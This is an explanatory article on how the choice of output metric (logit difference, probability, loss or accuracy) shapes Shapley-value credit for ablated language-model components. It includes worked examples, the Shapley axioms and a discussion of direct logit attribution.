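# How the output metric shapes Shapley credit for language model components

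## Coalitions of model components and the Shapley value

Shapley attribution divides a language model's performance among the parts that produce it. A researcher switches parts of the model off in many combinations, scores the output each time, and credits each part with the average amount by which its presence raised the score. The rule comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups share what they earn together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s, and *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) uses it to split a harvest between a landlord and the peasants who work the land. In a language model, the players are components, which are any parts a researcher can switch off separately, such as an attention head, a neuron, an MLP block (the bank of neurons inside a layer) or a whole layer.

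### From component outputs to a prediction

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, its embedding. Each attention head and MLP block then takes the current vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, at the last position of the prompt, it is a plain sum

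$$h = e + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n,$$

where $e$ is the embedding and $c_i$ is the output of component $i$.

To predict the next token the model normalises $h$ and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token $w$ a raw score, its logit $z_w$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

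*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole readout as $\text{Softmax}(\text{LN}(h)W_U)$, where LN is the normalisation and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that a single logit therefore has no absolute scale. Only differences between logits carry information about the prediction.

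Ferrando and colleagues write each logit as a sum with one term per component, which they can do because matrix multiplication distributes over addition. They leave out the final normalisation, which complicates the sum because it divides $h$ by a standard deviation that depends on all the components at once. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) freezes this standard deviation at its value in the ordinary run, so that the terms add up approximately to the logit.

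All of this describes a single run of the intact model. Removing a component changes the input to every later component and may change their outputs. The effect of removing several components together can therefore differ from the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, even though their outputs add in the residual stream.

### Ablation and the two choices inside a score

A neural network has no natural "off" state for its components, so ablating one means replacing its output with a fixed substitute. *Shapley Head Pruning* (Held and Yang, 2022) multiplies each attention head by a gate set to 0 or 1, so the substitute is zero. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020), which studies image classifiers, uses the component's mean output over a set of validation images, which preserves the average signal to later layers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda,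 2024) describes the mean as slightly more principled, because an activation of zero has no special meaning to the network.

The substitute activations can also come from another prompt. If the prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the substitutes come from "The Louvre is in", the experiment identifies components that process the landmark but misses those that do the same thing for both prompts, such as any that recognize the text as English.

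A coalition $S$ is the set of components left intact while all the others are ablated. The characteristic function $v$ gives every coalition a score, $v(S)$, and two separate decisions go into it. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, have useful names for them. Their players are the text and image tokens fed to a vision-language model, not components, but the structure carries over: an "imputer" settles what happens to the absent players, and a "link" turns the raw output into the number that enters the game. For components,

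$$v(S) = m(f_S(x)),$$

where $f_S$ is the model with everything outside $S$ ablated, $x$ is the prompt and $m$ is the metric.

A clean comparison of metrics holds the ablation fixed, because changing the substitute for an ablated component changes the model's computation. The metric affects only the number calculated from the output, so the same runs can be scored with several metrics. This adds very little compute, since nearly all of it goes to running the model.

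### The Shapley value

The marginal contribution of component $i$ to a coalition $S$ that lacks it is $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. This number usually depends on which other components are present. Shapley's solution is to imagine the components joining one at a time in a random order, every order being equally likely, and to take the expected marginal contribution:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right].$$

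Here $\pi$ runs over all $n!$ orders of the $n$ components, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of components that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Many orders put the same set in front of $i$, so grouping them gives an equivalent formula over coalitions. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, write out both forms:

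$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right],$$

with $N$ for the set of all components. For three components, joining nobody has weight 1/3, joining each possible single partner has weight 1/6, and joining both others has weight 1/3. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses this three-player case inside a single attention head, with the head's query, key and value channels as the players and activations from a corrupted prompt as the substitutes.

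Two components are enough to work the calculation by hand. Take a prompt that Heimersheim and Nanda use as an example, "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next token is "Mary". Let the score be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", let heads A and B be the only players, and leave the rest of the model alone throughout. Suppose the four runs give these (invented) scores:

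| Heads left intact | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 1 |
| A only | 3 |
| B only | 2 |
| A and B | 6 |

If A joins first, it adds 3 − 1 = 2, and B then adds 6 − 3 = 3. If B joins first, it adds 2 − 1 = 1, and A then adds 6 − 2 = 4. Averaging over the two orders gives A a Shapley value of (2 + 4)/2 = 3 and B a value of (3 + 1)/2 = 2.

Each head is worth more when the other is present. The size of that effect is their interaction:

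$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{A only}) - v(\text{B only}) + v(\text{neither}) = 6 - 3 - 2 + 1 = 2.$$

The same definition applies in a larger model, with the other components held fixed in a chosen state across all four runs. A positive interaction looks like synergy, and a negative one looks like redundancy. If each component adds the same amount to the score whichever others are present, the score is additive, every interaction is zero, and the order in which components join does not matter.

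The Shapley value hides interactions by splitting them between the components involved. Head A adds 2 on its own and receives 1, half of its interaction with head B, for a total of 3. Head B adds 1 on its own and receives the other half, for a total of 2. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses this split to approximate Shapley values for attention heads, adding half of each pairwise interaction to a head's solo term and ignoring effects that need three or more heads. It computes its scores from the entropy of the heads' attention patterns rather than from the model's predictions, which suggests how freely researchers choose $v$.

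Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute because the number of coalitions grows exponentially. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026), which divides a GPU's energy use among the requests it serves together, counts 255 runs for 8 requests and about 4.3 billion for 32. XLM-R Base, the language model in Held and Yang's experiments, has 144 attention heads and therefore about $2 \times 10^{43}$ coalitions. In practice, researchers estimate the values by sampling random orders, and some sampling schemes skip the small coalitions.

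Even approximate Shapley values can be useful. Ghorbani and Zou removed the 10 highest-valued filters, out of more than 17,000, from the image classifier Inception-v3, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters did not change it. Held and Yang removed attention heads with negative values from a language model. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 3.7 points in all fifteen languages, though the gain was not statistically significant in three of them. Both experiments used accuracy to compute the values and to check the results, so they are good evidence that Shapley values can find components that matter to a given metric, but they don't show which metric to use.

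### Why the credits always add up

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The credits sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the score of the full model minus the score of the fully ablated one.
- **Symmetry.** Two components that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them receive equal credit.
- **Null player.** A component that never changes the score receives zero.
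- **Linearity.** If the score is a sum of two scores, each component's credit is the sum of its two credits, and multiplying the score by a constant multiplies every credit by it.

Linearity, the most practical of these properties, means that the credits for an average score over many prompts are the averages of the credits for each prompt. In an example from Ghorbani and Zou, hospitals that cannot share patient data could each compute credits on their own cases, and someone else could add them up. But linearity covers only sums and constant multiples of scores, so applying a nonlinear function such as softmax to a score generally changes how credit is divided among the components.

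The Shapley value is unique only if one accepts all the axioms. Kumar and colleagues note that dropping symmetry, linearity or the null-player axiom allows other ways of dividing the total. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) proves that the axioms single out the value even when they apply only to the game at hand and to combinations of its subgames, rather than to every possible game. This result suits interpretability work, where a researcher normally has one model and one $v$.

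Efficiency sounds like a guarantee of quality, so it is worth seeing how little it takes to prove. Pick any order of the components, $i_1, i_2, \dots, i_n$, and add up the marginal contributions along it:

$$[v(\{i_1\}) - v(\emptyset)] + [v(\{i_1,i_2\}) - v(\{i_1\})] + \dots + [v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i_n\})].$$

When we add up the components' contributions in one order, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these scores cancel and leave $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. This total is the same for every order, so the average over orders is also $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. That average is the sum of the Shapley values. In the example, 3 + 2 = 5 = 6 − 1.

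The proof assumes nothing about $v$, so it holds even if $v$ measures joules of GPU energy or assigns each coalition a random score. Checking that the Shapley values sum correctly can therefore expose a bug in the code, but it provides no evidence in favour of the metric.

The subtraction of $v(\emptyset)$ is easy to overlook. Game theorists usually assume that an empty coalition has a value of zero, so Ghorbani and Zou state that the credits sum to $V(N)$, the full network's performance. Under their formula, this is true only if the fully ablated network scores zero. A language model with every head ablated still produces output that can be scored. On a three-way classification task with balanced answers, for example, a model that always gives the same answer is right a third of the time. Held and Yang explicitly subtract the score of the model with no heads, which leaves every marginal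 contribution unchanged.

### Four metrics

Shapley's construction assumes that players measure their gains on a common scale and can transfer them freely to one another, so that a single number can describe a coalition's worth. In economics, money makes both possible. For attention heads, the output metric supplies the common scale, and published work on language models mostly uses four metrics. In the formulas below, $w$ is the correct token and $o$ is the foil, a wrong token chosen for comparison.

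**Logit difference** is $z_w - z_o$. By the softmax formula, it equals $\ln(p_w/p_o)$, the log-odds of the correct token against the foil, measured in nats (the unit of natural logarithms). One extra nat multiplies these odds by about 2.72. The example above used this metric.

**Probability** is $p_w$, a number from 0 to 1. It depends on the logits of the entire vocabulary, through the denominator of the softmax.

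**Loss** is the negative log-probability, $-\ln p_w$, averaged over the tokens the model has to predict and measured in nats per token. Language models are pretrained to minimise it. A helpful component lowers the loss, so its credit is negative unless the researcher flips the sign.

**Accuracy** is the share of prompts on which the correct token has the highest logit of all. A single prompt scores 1 or 0.

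We now score the same two runs of the example, one with both heads intact and one with both ablated, on each metric. For simplicity, we assume that the probabilities of "Mary" and "John" sum to 1.

| Metric | Both intact | Both ablated | Sum of the credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 6 | 1 | 5 nats of log-odds |
| Probability | 0.998 | 0.731 | 0.27 |
| Loss | 0.002 | 0.313 | −0.31 nats per token |
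| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model and the ablations are the same in every row, and only the metric differs. In each row, the Shapley values correctly sum to the total change in that row's metric. Together, the two heads multiply the odds of "Mary" over "John" by almost 150, but they don't change accuracy, so their Shapley values for accuracy sum to zero.

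## How a nonlinear metric changes the credit of additive components

The two heads in the example above interact even in the logit difference, which makes it hard to see how much each metric contributes. A cleaner test case is a model whose components simply add. Suppose each component $i$ raises the logit difference by a fixed amount $w_i$, whichever others are present:

$$u(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i.$$

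The baseline $b$ is the logit difference with every component ablated. The metric then applies some function $g$ to this number:

$$v(S) = g(u(S)).$$

For the logit difference, $g(u) = u$. To keep the other metrics simple, suppose the model gives all its probability to the correct token and the foil. The probability of the correct token is then the logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, and its log-probability (the loss with its sign flipped) is $\ln \sigma(u)$. Accuracy on a single prompt is a step function, equal to 1 if $u$ is positive and 0 if it is negative.

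Real components need not add this neatly, but if we assume that they do, any interaction in $v$ must come from $g$.

### Only a straight-line metric keeps the credit

In the additive game $u$, component $i$ contributes $w_i$ to every coalition it joins, so its Shapley value is $w_i$. An affine metric $g(t) = \alpha t + \beta$ only multiplies these credits by $\alpha$. By linearity, scoring with $\alpha u$ turns a credit of $w_i$ into $\alpha w_i$. The constant $\beta$, treated as a separate game, does not change when a component joins, so the null-player axiom gives every component zero credit for it. Switching from nats to bits therefore rescales all credits by the same factor, and subtracting a fixed reference score leaves them unchanged.

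The converse needs only efficiency. Suppose that a metric has one fixed exchange rate $\alpha$, so that $\phi_i = \alpha w_i$ in every additive game. Consider games with a single component. Efficiency gives that component the whole change in the score, so

$$g(b + w) - g(b) = \alpha w$$

for every $b$ and $w$. Setting $b = 0$ gives $g(w) = g(0) + \alpha w$, which is a straight line. A curved metric therefore has no single exchange rate between logits and credit.

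*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, by Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, uses two people, Alice and Bob, to illustrate how the same change in log-odds can change probability by different amounts. A logistic regression predicts each person's risk of a bad outcome, and raising one input by one unit adds ln 5, or about 1.61 nats, to either person's log-odds. This raises Alice's risk by 0.257, from 0.10 to 0.357, and Bob's by 0.375, from 0.25 to 0.625. Only Bob crosses the 0.5 threshold for "high risk".

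### A bend in the metric creates interactions

With two components, the interaction under the metric $g$ is

$$I = [g(b + w_1 + w_2) - g(b + w_2)] - [g(b + w_1) - g(b)].$$

Both brackets measure what component 1 adds to the score. The component moves the logit difference by $w_1$ in both, but it starts from $b + w_2$ in the first and from $b$ in the second. If $g$ is linear, the starting point makes no difference and $I$ is zero. If both contributions are positive and $g$ flattens as it rises, component 1 adds less when component 2 is already present, so the pair looks redundant. If $g$ steepens instead, component 1 adds more and the pair looks synergistic. The labels swap when the contributions have opposite signs. With a flattening metric, a helpful component and a harmful one look synergistic because the harmful one lowers the logit difference to where $g$ is steeper, so the helpful one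 adds more.

The logistic function gets steeper up to $u = 0$ and flatter after it, so it can make the same components appear either synergistic or redundant. For example, two components that each add 2 logits can be scored by probability from three different baselines.

| Baseline | Neither | One | Both | Interaction | Credit for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.28 | 0.241 |
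| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.381 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | +0.28 | 0.241 |

In logits, each component adds exactly 2 in every row, but the probability it adds depends on the baseline and the order. From a baseline of 0, whichever component joins first adds 0.381 and the other adds only 0.101. A researcher who saw only these probabilities might conclude that either component can do the other's job. From a baseline of −4, the first adds 0.101 and the second adds 0.381, so the components seem to need each other. From −2, the two steps cover parts of the curve that are symmetric around zero, so they are equally large and the interaction is zero.

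The credit in the last column is 0.241 for both baseline 0 and baseline −4. It equals the solo effect plus half the interaction, which is 0.381 − 0.140 for baseline 0 and 0.101 + 0.140 for baseline −4. A reader therefore cannot tell from the credits alone whether the components appear redundant or synergistic.

In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) treat the input features of a classifier as the players. They break a prediction into the effects of single features, pairs, triples and so on, and show that the Shapley value divides each effect evenly among the features involved. A feature can take part in several interactions and still receive zero credit if its positive and negative shares cancel.

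They also prove that Shapley values recover a sum of separate feature effects exactly, however nonlinear each effect is in its own feature. Similarly, a neuron or MLP block can compute a highly nonlinear function and still be additive in the sense used here, if it adds the same amount to the score in every coalition. Interactions arise when a nonlinearity is applied after the contributions are summed, as a nonlinear metric is.

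### Three components under four metrics

The effect on credit is easier to see when the components contribute different amounts. In this example, X adds 3 logits, Y adds 2 and Z adds 1 to a baseline of −3.5. These are the eight coalitions, scored on each metric.

| Components left intact | Logit difference | Probability | Log-probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −3.5 | 0.029 | −3.530 | 0 |
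| X | −0.5 | 0.378 | −0.974 | 0 |
| Y | −1.5 | 0.182 | −1.701 | 0 |
| Z | −2.5 | 0.076 | −2.579 | 0 |
| X and Y | 1.5 | 0.818 | −0.201 | 1 |
| X and Z | 0.5 | 0.622 | −0.474 | 1 |
| Y and Z | −0.5 | 0.378 | −0.974 | 0 |
| X, Y and Z | 2.5 | 0.924 | −0.079 | 1 |

X's credit in probability is a weighted average of its marginal contributions to each coalition of the other components. X adds 0.348 on its own, 0.635 when only Y is present, 0.547 when only Z is present and 0.547 when both are. The Shapley weights for three players are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which give X a credit of 0.495. The same calculation for every component and metric gives the following credits.

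| Metric | X | Y | Z | Sum | Shares of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 50%, 33%, 17% |
| Probability | 0.495 | 0.275 | 0.124 | 0.895 | 55%, 31%, 14% |
| Log-probability | 1.751 | 1.137 | 0.562 | 3.451 | 51%, 33%, 16% |
| Accuracy | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 | 67%, 17%, 17% |

(Rounding accounts for the differences of 0.001 between the credits and their sums.) Accuracy gives Y and Z equal credit, although Y adds twice as many logits, because each of them changes the answer only when it joins X alone. (Game theorists would recognise this row as a small voting game.)

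Much of a Shapley value can come from the metric, as Z's credit in probability shows. On its own, Z raises the probability by only 0.047. Its half-shares of the pair interactions with X and Y add 0.173, and its third of the three-way interaction subtracts 0.096. Z's Shapley value is therefore 0.124, more than twice its solo effect. The three components don't interact in logits, so all of these interactions come from the logistic curve.

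Log-probability also creates large interactions, yet the credit still splits almost exactly 3 : 2 : 1. With Z ablated, for example, the interaction between X and Y is −1.06 nats. The ratio holds because the Shapley value averages over all orders, which pairs each order with its reverse. In the order Z, X, Y, adding X raises the logit difference from −2.5 to 0.5. In the reverse order Y, X, Z, adding X raises it from −1.5 to 1.5. These two intervals are mirror images around −0.5, the midpoint between the baseline and the full model's logit difference, so any part of the log-probability curve that is symmetric about that midpoint cancels when we average X's credit over the two orders.

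For log-probability, the remainder after this cancellation is close to a straight line. (If the midpoint were exactly 0, the remainder would be exactly straight, and each component would receive half its logits as credit.) For probability, the remainder is an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle, which favours large components because they are more likely to carry the score across the steep part. For accuracy, the entire rise happens at one point, which favours X even more.

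The same cancellation explains why large interactions do not always distort the shares. If the metric is the square of the logit difference, for example, the credits are $\phi_i = (2b + \sum_j w_j)\,w_i$. As with any curved metric, the exchange rate varies from one game to the next, but within a game the credits stay proportional to the $w_i$.

### On one prompt, the order survives

In all four rows of the credits table, X receives at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z. This holds for every increasing metric. To see why, write out the Shapley values of two components $i$ and $j$ and subtract one from the other. For each coalition $S$ containing neither of them, the terms $v(S)$ and $v(S \cup \{i,j\})$ cancel, which leaves

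$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\right].$$

If $w_i \ge w_j$, then $u(S \cup \{i\}) \ge u(S \cup \{j\})$ for every such $S$. An increasing $g$ preserves that inequality, so every bracket is zero or positive. Since all the weights are positive, $\phi_i \ge \phi_j$. If $g$ is strictly increasing, as probability and log-probability are, components with different contributions receive different credits. A step function can produce ties, as it did for Y and Z, but it cannot put Z ahead of Y.

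Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove this result in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* for games whose players are training examples. They call a score of the form $g(b + \sum w_i)$ a monotonically transformed modular function. One case is a kernel classifier, which adds up a weighted vote from each training example and predicts the sign of the total. Whether it classifies one test case correctly is a step function of a sum, like accuracy on one prompt. They conclude that for such scores, the $k$ players with the highest Shapley values always form the best coalition of size $k$. So if heads are additive on a prompt, a researcher who wants to keep the best ten can rank them by Shapley value under any strictly increasing metric and make the same choice.

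The guarantee covers only signed order, but many researchers rank components by the absolute value of their credit. Suppose one component adds 3 logits, two others each subtract 2, and the baseline is 0.5. When the metric is accuracy, the helpful component receives +1/3 and each harmful one receives −2/3. The signed order is correct, but ranking by absolute value puts the component with the largest effect on the logits last.

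### Averaging over prompts can reverse the order

Researchers usually use more than one prompt, and the guarantee fails when they average scores across prompts. For example, suppose a new component A acts only on prompt 1, where the baseline is 4 and A adds 4 logits. A new component B acts only on prompt 2, where the baseline is −0.5 and B adds 1 logit. Each component's credit for the average score is half its credit on the prompt where it acts.

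| Metric, averaged over both prompts | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2 | 0.5 |
| Probability | 0.009 | 0.122 |
| Log-probability | 0.009 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0.5 |

A gets four times as much credit as B in logits, but B gets more credit on every other metric. The model already gives the correct token on prompt 1 a probability of 0.982 without A, so A's 4 logits can raise it by less than 0.02. B raises the probability of the correct token on prompt 2 from 0.378 to 0.622, which changes the answer from wrong to right.

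This reversal happens because an increase of one logit raises the probability far more on prompt 2 than on prompt 1. Interactions play no part, since only one component acts on each prompt. The proof for a single prompt does not extend to averages over prompts, because the average probability is not an increasing function of the average logit difference. With only A intact, the average logit difference is 3.75 and the average probability is 0.689. With only B intact, the average logit difference falls to 2.25 but the average probability rises to 0.802.

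A related problem arises when Shapley values are used to select training data. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, compare a classifier's correctness on a single validation example with its accuracy over a whole validation set. They prove that the Shapley values of a subset of the training data are a good guide to whether a classifier trained on it gets a single example right, assuming that each training example either never hurts or never helps the prediction. The values are a poor guide to accuracy over the whole validation set, because subsets with the same total Shapley value differ widely in accuracy. Tian and colleagues attribute this to specialisation. Two training examples can have equal average values while one helps with the first class and the other with the second, so picking the examples with the highest averages can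 produce a set that repeatedly covers the same class.

Attention heads may specialise similarly, for example in different kinds of prompt. If they do, an average credit of 0.1 could belong to a head that helps a little on every prompt or to one that helps a lot on a tenth of them. A researcher who averaged separate credits for each prompt can look at those credits to distinguish the two cases without further computation.

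### How averaging enters a single explanation

The same reversal can occur when a researcher explains only one prediction, if the ablation involves an average. *How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, a documentation page for SHAP, a widely used library for Shapley explanations, gives a small example. The players are input features of a made-up model. Its log-odds start at 0, gain 1 if feature A is above 0, and gain 100 if feature B is above 1.5. In the row being explained, both features equal 0, so the log-odds stay at 0.

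To score a coalition, the software keeps the coalition's features at their actual values, fills in the others from each of 500 randomly generated background rows, and averages the 500 outputs. On the log-odds scale, A receives −0.506 and B receives −6.0. On the probability scale, A receives −0.113 and B receives −0.027. B's credit is almost twelve times A's in log-odds but less than a quarter of A's in probability.

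The background rows correspond to the prompts above. The log-odds credits imply that A is above 0 in 253 of the 500 rows and that B is above 1.5 in only 30. In log-odds, the explained row therefore lacks an average bonus of 253/500 = 0.506 for A and 30 × 100/500 = 6 for B. In probability, A's bonus raises the output from 0.5 to 0.731, a gain of 0.231 in about half of the rows, while B's bonus raises it from 0.5 to at most 1 in only 6% of rows. Multiplying the gains by these frequencies gives about 0.117 for A and 0.03 for B. The few rows with both bonuses account for the small difference from the reported credits. If we used a single background row with both bonuses, B would outweigh A on either scale, as the single-prompt result requires.

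The probability and log-odds scales are both valid, but they can rank the same two changes in opposite order. Moving from 98% to 99.99% takes about 5.3 nats of evidence and adds about 2 percentage points, while moving from 50% to 60% takes about 0.4 nats and adds 10 points. SHAP recommends the probability scale to users who care only about percentage points and the log-odds scale to those who want to add and subtract evidence.

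A researcher who averages must also decide whether to do so before or after applying the metric. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that the log-odds of an average probability generally differ from the average log-odds, so the two procedures define different games. Suppose the missing features leave the log-odds equally likely to be 0 or 4. The average log-odds are 2, equivalent to a probability of 0.881, but the average probability is 0.741, equivalent to log-odds of 1.05. The same choice arises for language models when a researcher ablates a component by substituting its outputs from many other prompts. Two studies that both report credits in log-odds may therefore not be comparable, because one may have averaged probabilities and the other log-odds.

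### How often the metrics disagree

The examples so far show that reversals are possible, but not how common they are. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) measured how often they occur in a logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed features. They scored the model by log-odds, by probability and by a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to accept a credit application. A coalition's score is the expected outcome when only its features are known. For each setting, they simulated a million cases and counted how often two of the scores gave a feature credits of opposite sign.

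The table shows the results for average log-odds of 0. The rows differ in how widely the two features' contributions to the log-odds vary.

| Standard deviations of the contributions | Log-odds vs probability | Probability vs decision | Log-odds vs decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.00% | 21.63% | 21.63% |
| 2 and 1 | 6.45% | 17.51% | 21.63% |
| 200 and 100 | 21.34% | 0.30% | 21.63% |

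The pattern follows from the shape of the logistic curve. When the log-odds vary by only a few hundredths across coalitions, the curve is nearly straight over that range, and probability behaves like an affine metric. When they vary by hundreds, nearly every coalition falls on one of the curve's flat ends, and probability behaves like a step function. How much a curved metric distorts credit therefore depends on how far the coalitions spread along the curve. Full ablation usually spreads them much further than removing one component at a time.

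The top feature differed between metrics less often. In the middle row's setting, it differed between log-odds and probability in 3.53% of cases, and between log-odds and the decision in 6.95%. When Kumar and Chandran raised the average log-odds to 1, these rates rose to 5.53% and 10.77%. The metric also affected overall importance, which they calculated by summing the absolute credits over all cases. A feature whose contribution had five times the standard deviation of the other's was 5 times as important in log-odds, 6.4 times in probability and 6.3 times for the decision.

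With fixed substitutes on a single prompt, two increasing metrics cannot give a component credits of opposite signs. If $w_i$ is positive and $g$ is increasing, every marginal contribution of component $i$ is zero or positive, and so is their average. Signs can disagree in Kumar and Chandran's setting because learning a feature's value both shifts the expected log-odds and narrows the range in which the log-odds might fall. Log-odds credit reflects only the shift, while credit for probability or the decision also depends on the narrowing, because both are nonlinear functions of the log-odds.

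In one example, both features are exactly at their means, the average log-odds are 1, and the contributions have standard deviations of 2 and 1. Both features get zero credit in log-odds because knowing them doesn't change the expected log-odds. In probability, Kumar and Chandran's formulas give them about +0.07 and +0.02. Knowing the features rules out some very low log-odds, where the probability would have dropped sharply, and some very high ones, where it would hardly have risen, so the expected probability rises. The feature with the wider spread gets more credit because knowing it removes more uncertainty.

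Replacing a component with its mean or with zero avoids this second effect on any one prompt, because a fixed substitute has no spread. The effect remains when researchers draw substitutes at random from other prompts and average the resulting probabilities. A component may then get positive credit even though it supports the correct token exactly as much as usual on this prompt. The percentages in the table should not be applied to language models, because they come from two features with a fixed ratio of spreads.

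Kumar and Chandran conclude that a model has no single Shapley explanation and that the score should be chosen to suit the use. A bank that wants to explain a rejection should compute credits for the decision, and one that wants to explain an estimated default rate should compute them for the probability.

### Credit when the scores do not add

Kumar and colleagues contrast two models in their critique of Shapley values as measures of importance. The first is linear with independent features, and the credit for feature $i$ is its coefficient times its value minus its mean, $\beta_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, which matches most people's idea of importance. The second multiplies together independent features that each have a mean of zero. If any feature is missing, the expected product is zero, so only the full coalition has a nonzero value. Each of the $d$ features therefore receives $1/d$ of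 the prediction, whatever its own value. For example, if the features equal 10, 2 and 0.5, the product is 10 and each one gets about 3.33.

A metric can produce this levelling even when the components' contributions add. X, Y and Z contribute 3, 2 and 1 logits. If the baseline drops from −3.5 to −5.5, the model gets the prompt right only when all three are present, so each gets a credit of 1/3 under accuracy. X's credit falls from 2/3 to 1/3 because the prompt is harder, although the components themselves haven't changed.

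Kumar and colleagues attribute the problem to the linearity axiom. They quote game theorists who call it "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms in their list, and they describe an alternative rule without it, which gives nothing to features that never change the score and splits the total equally among the rest. Such credits would be nearly useless for a linear model. They argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative about a non-additive model for someone who wants to know which change of input would move the prediction most.

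When the metric is the only source of non-additivity, an increasing metric does not reverse the signed order of the components' credits on a single prompt. It can shrink the differences between components or, if it is a step, erase them. The sizes of the credits are less reliable than their order. A component with twice the credit of another need not add twice as many logits, and components with equal credit on accuracy can make very unequal contributions.

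The argument is strongest when nobody knows whether the underlying scores add. Wang and colleagues give an example with three clients who supply training data for a shared model, which is tested on equal numbers of cases from three sources. In one scenario, each client holds data from a different source and raises accuracy by 1/3. In the other, clients 1 and 2 are complete duplicates, each holding data from the first two sources, and client 3 holds data from the third. All three clients receive a Shapley value of 1/3 in both scenarios, but removing client 2 lowers accuracy by 1/3 in the first and doesn't change it in the second.

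Such coincidences are unavoidable, because the Shapley value compresses $2^n - 1$ coalition scores (taking the empty coalition's score as zero) into $n$ credits. Wang and colleagues prove that if the scores can follow any pattern, no test based only on Shapley values is guaranteed to beat random guessing about which of two coalitions scores higher. If the scores are known to be an increasing function of a sum, the credits can rank two coalitions of equal size that differ in one member, because the coalition containing the member with the higher credit never scores lower. The credits cannot establish that the scores have this form, so a researcher has to check by looking for a transformation that makes the individual coalition scores additive.

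## Logit difference as the score

The logit difference is the natural first candidate for a scale on which components add. It removes the nonlinearity of softmax, leaving a sum of the components' contributions divided by one shared number.

### Why the softmax drops out

The logit difference equals $\ln(p_w/p_o)$ because the softmax normaliser, the last term in

$$\ln p_w = z_w - \ln \sum_k e^{z_k},$$

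is the same for every token and cancels when we subtract the foil's log-probability.

The milk sentence belongs to a standard test called indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, report an average logit difference of about 3.5 on this test for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. A logit difference of 3.5 means the correct name is $e^{3.5} \approx 33$ times as probable as the wrong one.

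With the normaliser gone, only the final normalisation and the unembedding stand between the residual stream $h$ and the score. The normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries of $h$, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a fixed scale and offset. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out that one can fold every step except the division into neighbouring weights. Let $d$ be the difference between the two tokens' unembedding directions after this folding, and $\beta$ a constant. The logit difference is then

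$$u = \beta + \frac{d \cdot e + d \cdot c_1 + \dots + d \cdot c_n}{\sigma}.$$

### Direct logit attribution

With $\sigma$ frozen at its ordinary value, each component has its own term, $a_i = d \cdot c_i / \sigma$. Computing these terms is called direct logit attribution. It takes a single run of the model and no ablation.

A component's Shapley value equals $a_i$ if the ablation substitutes zero, $\sigma$ is the same in every coalition, and no component's output depends on which others are present. If the ablation instead substitutes the component's mean output $\bar c_i$, the credit becomes $d \cdot (c_i - \bar c_i)/\sigma$, which excludes the part of its output that is the same in every context.

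That constant part can be large. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) finds that thousands of components push down the logit of every token in every context, while others push it up by a similar total. Constant outputs account for about half of these opposing contributions in GPT-2 and a quarter in Gemma-3 and Qwen. Zero ablation credits components for the constant part, while mean ablation keeps it in every coalition, so no component receives credit for it.

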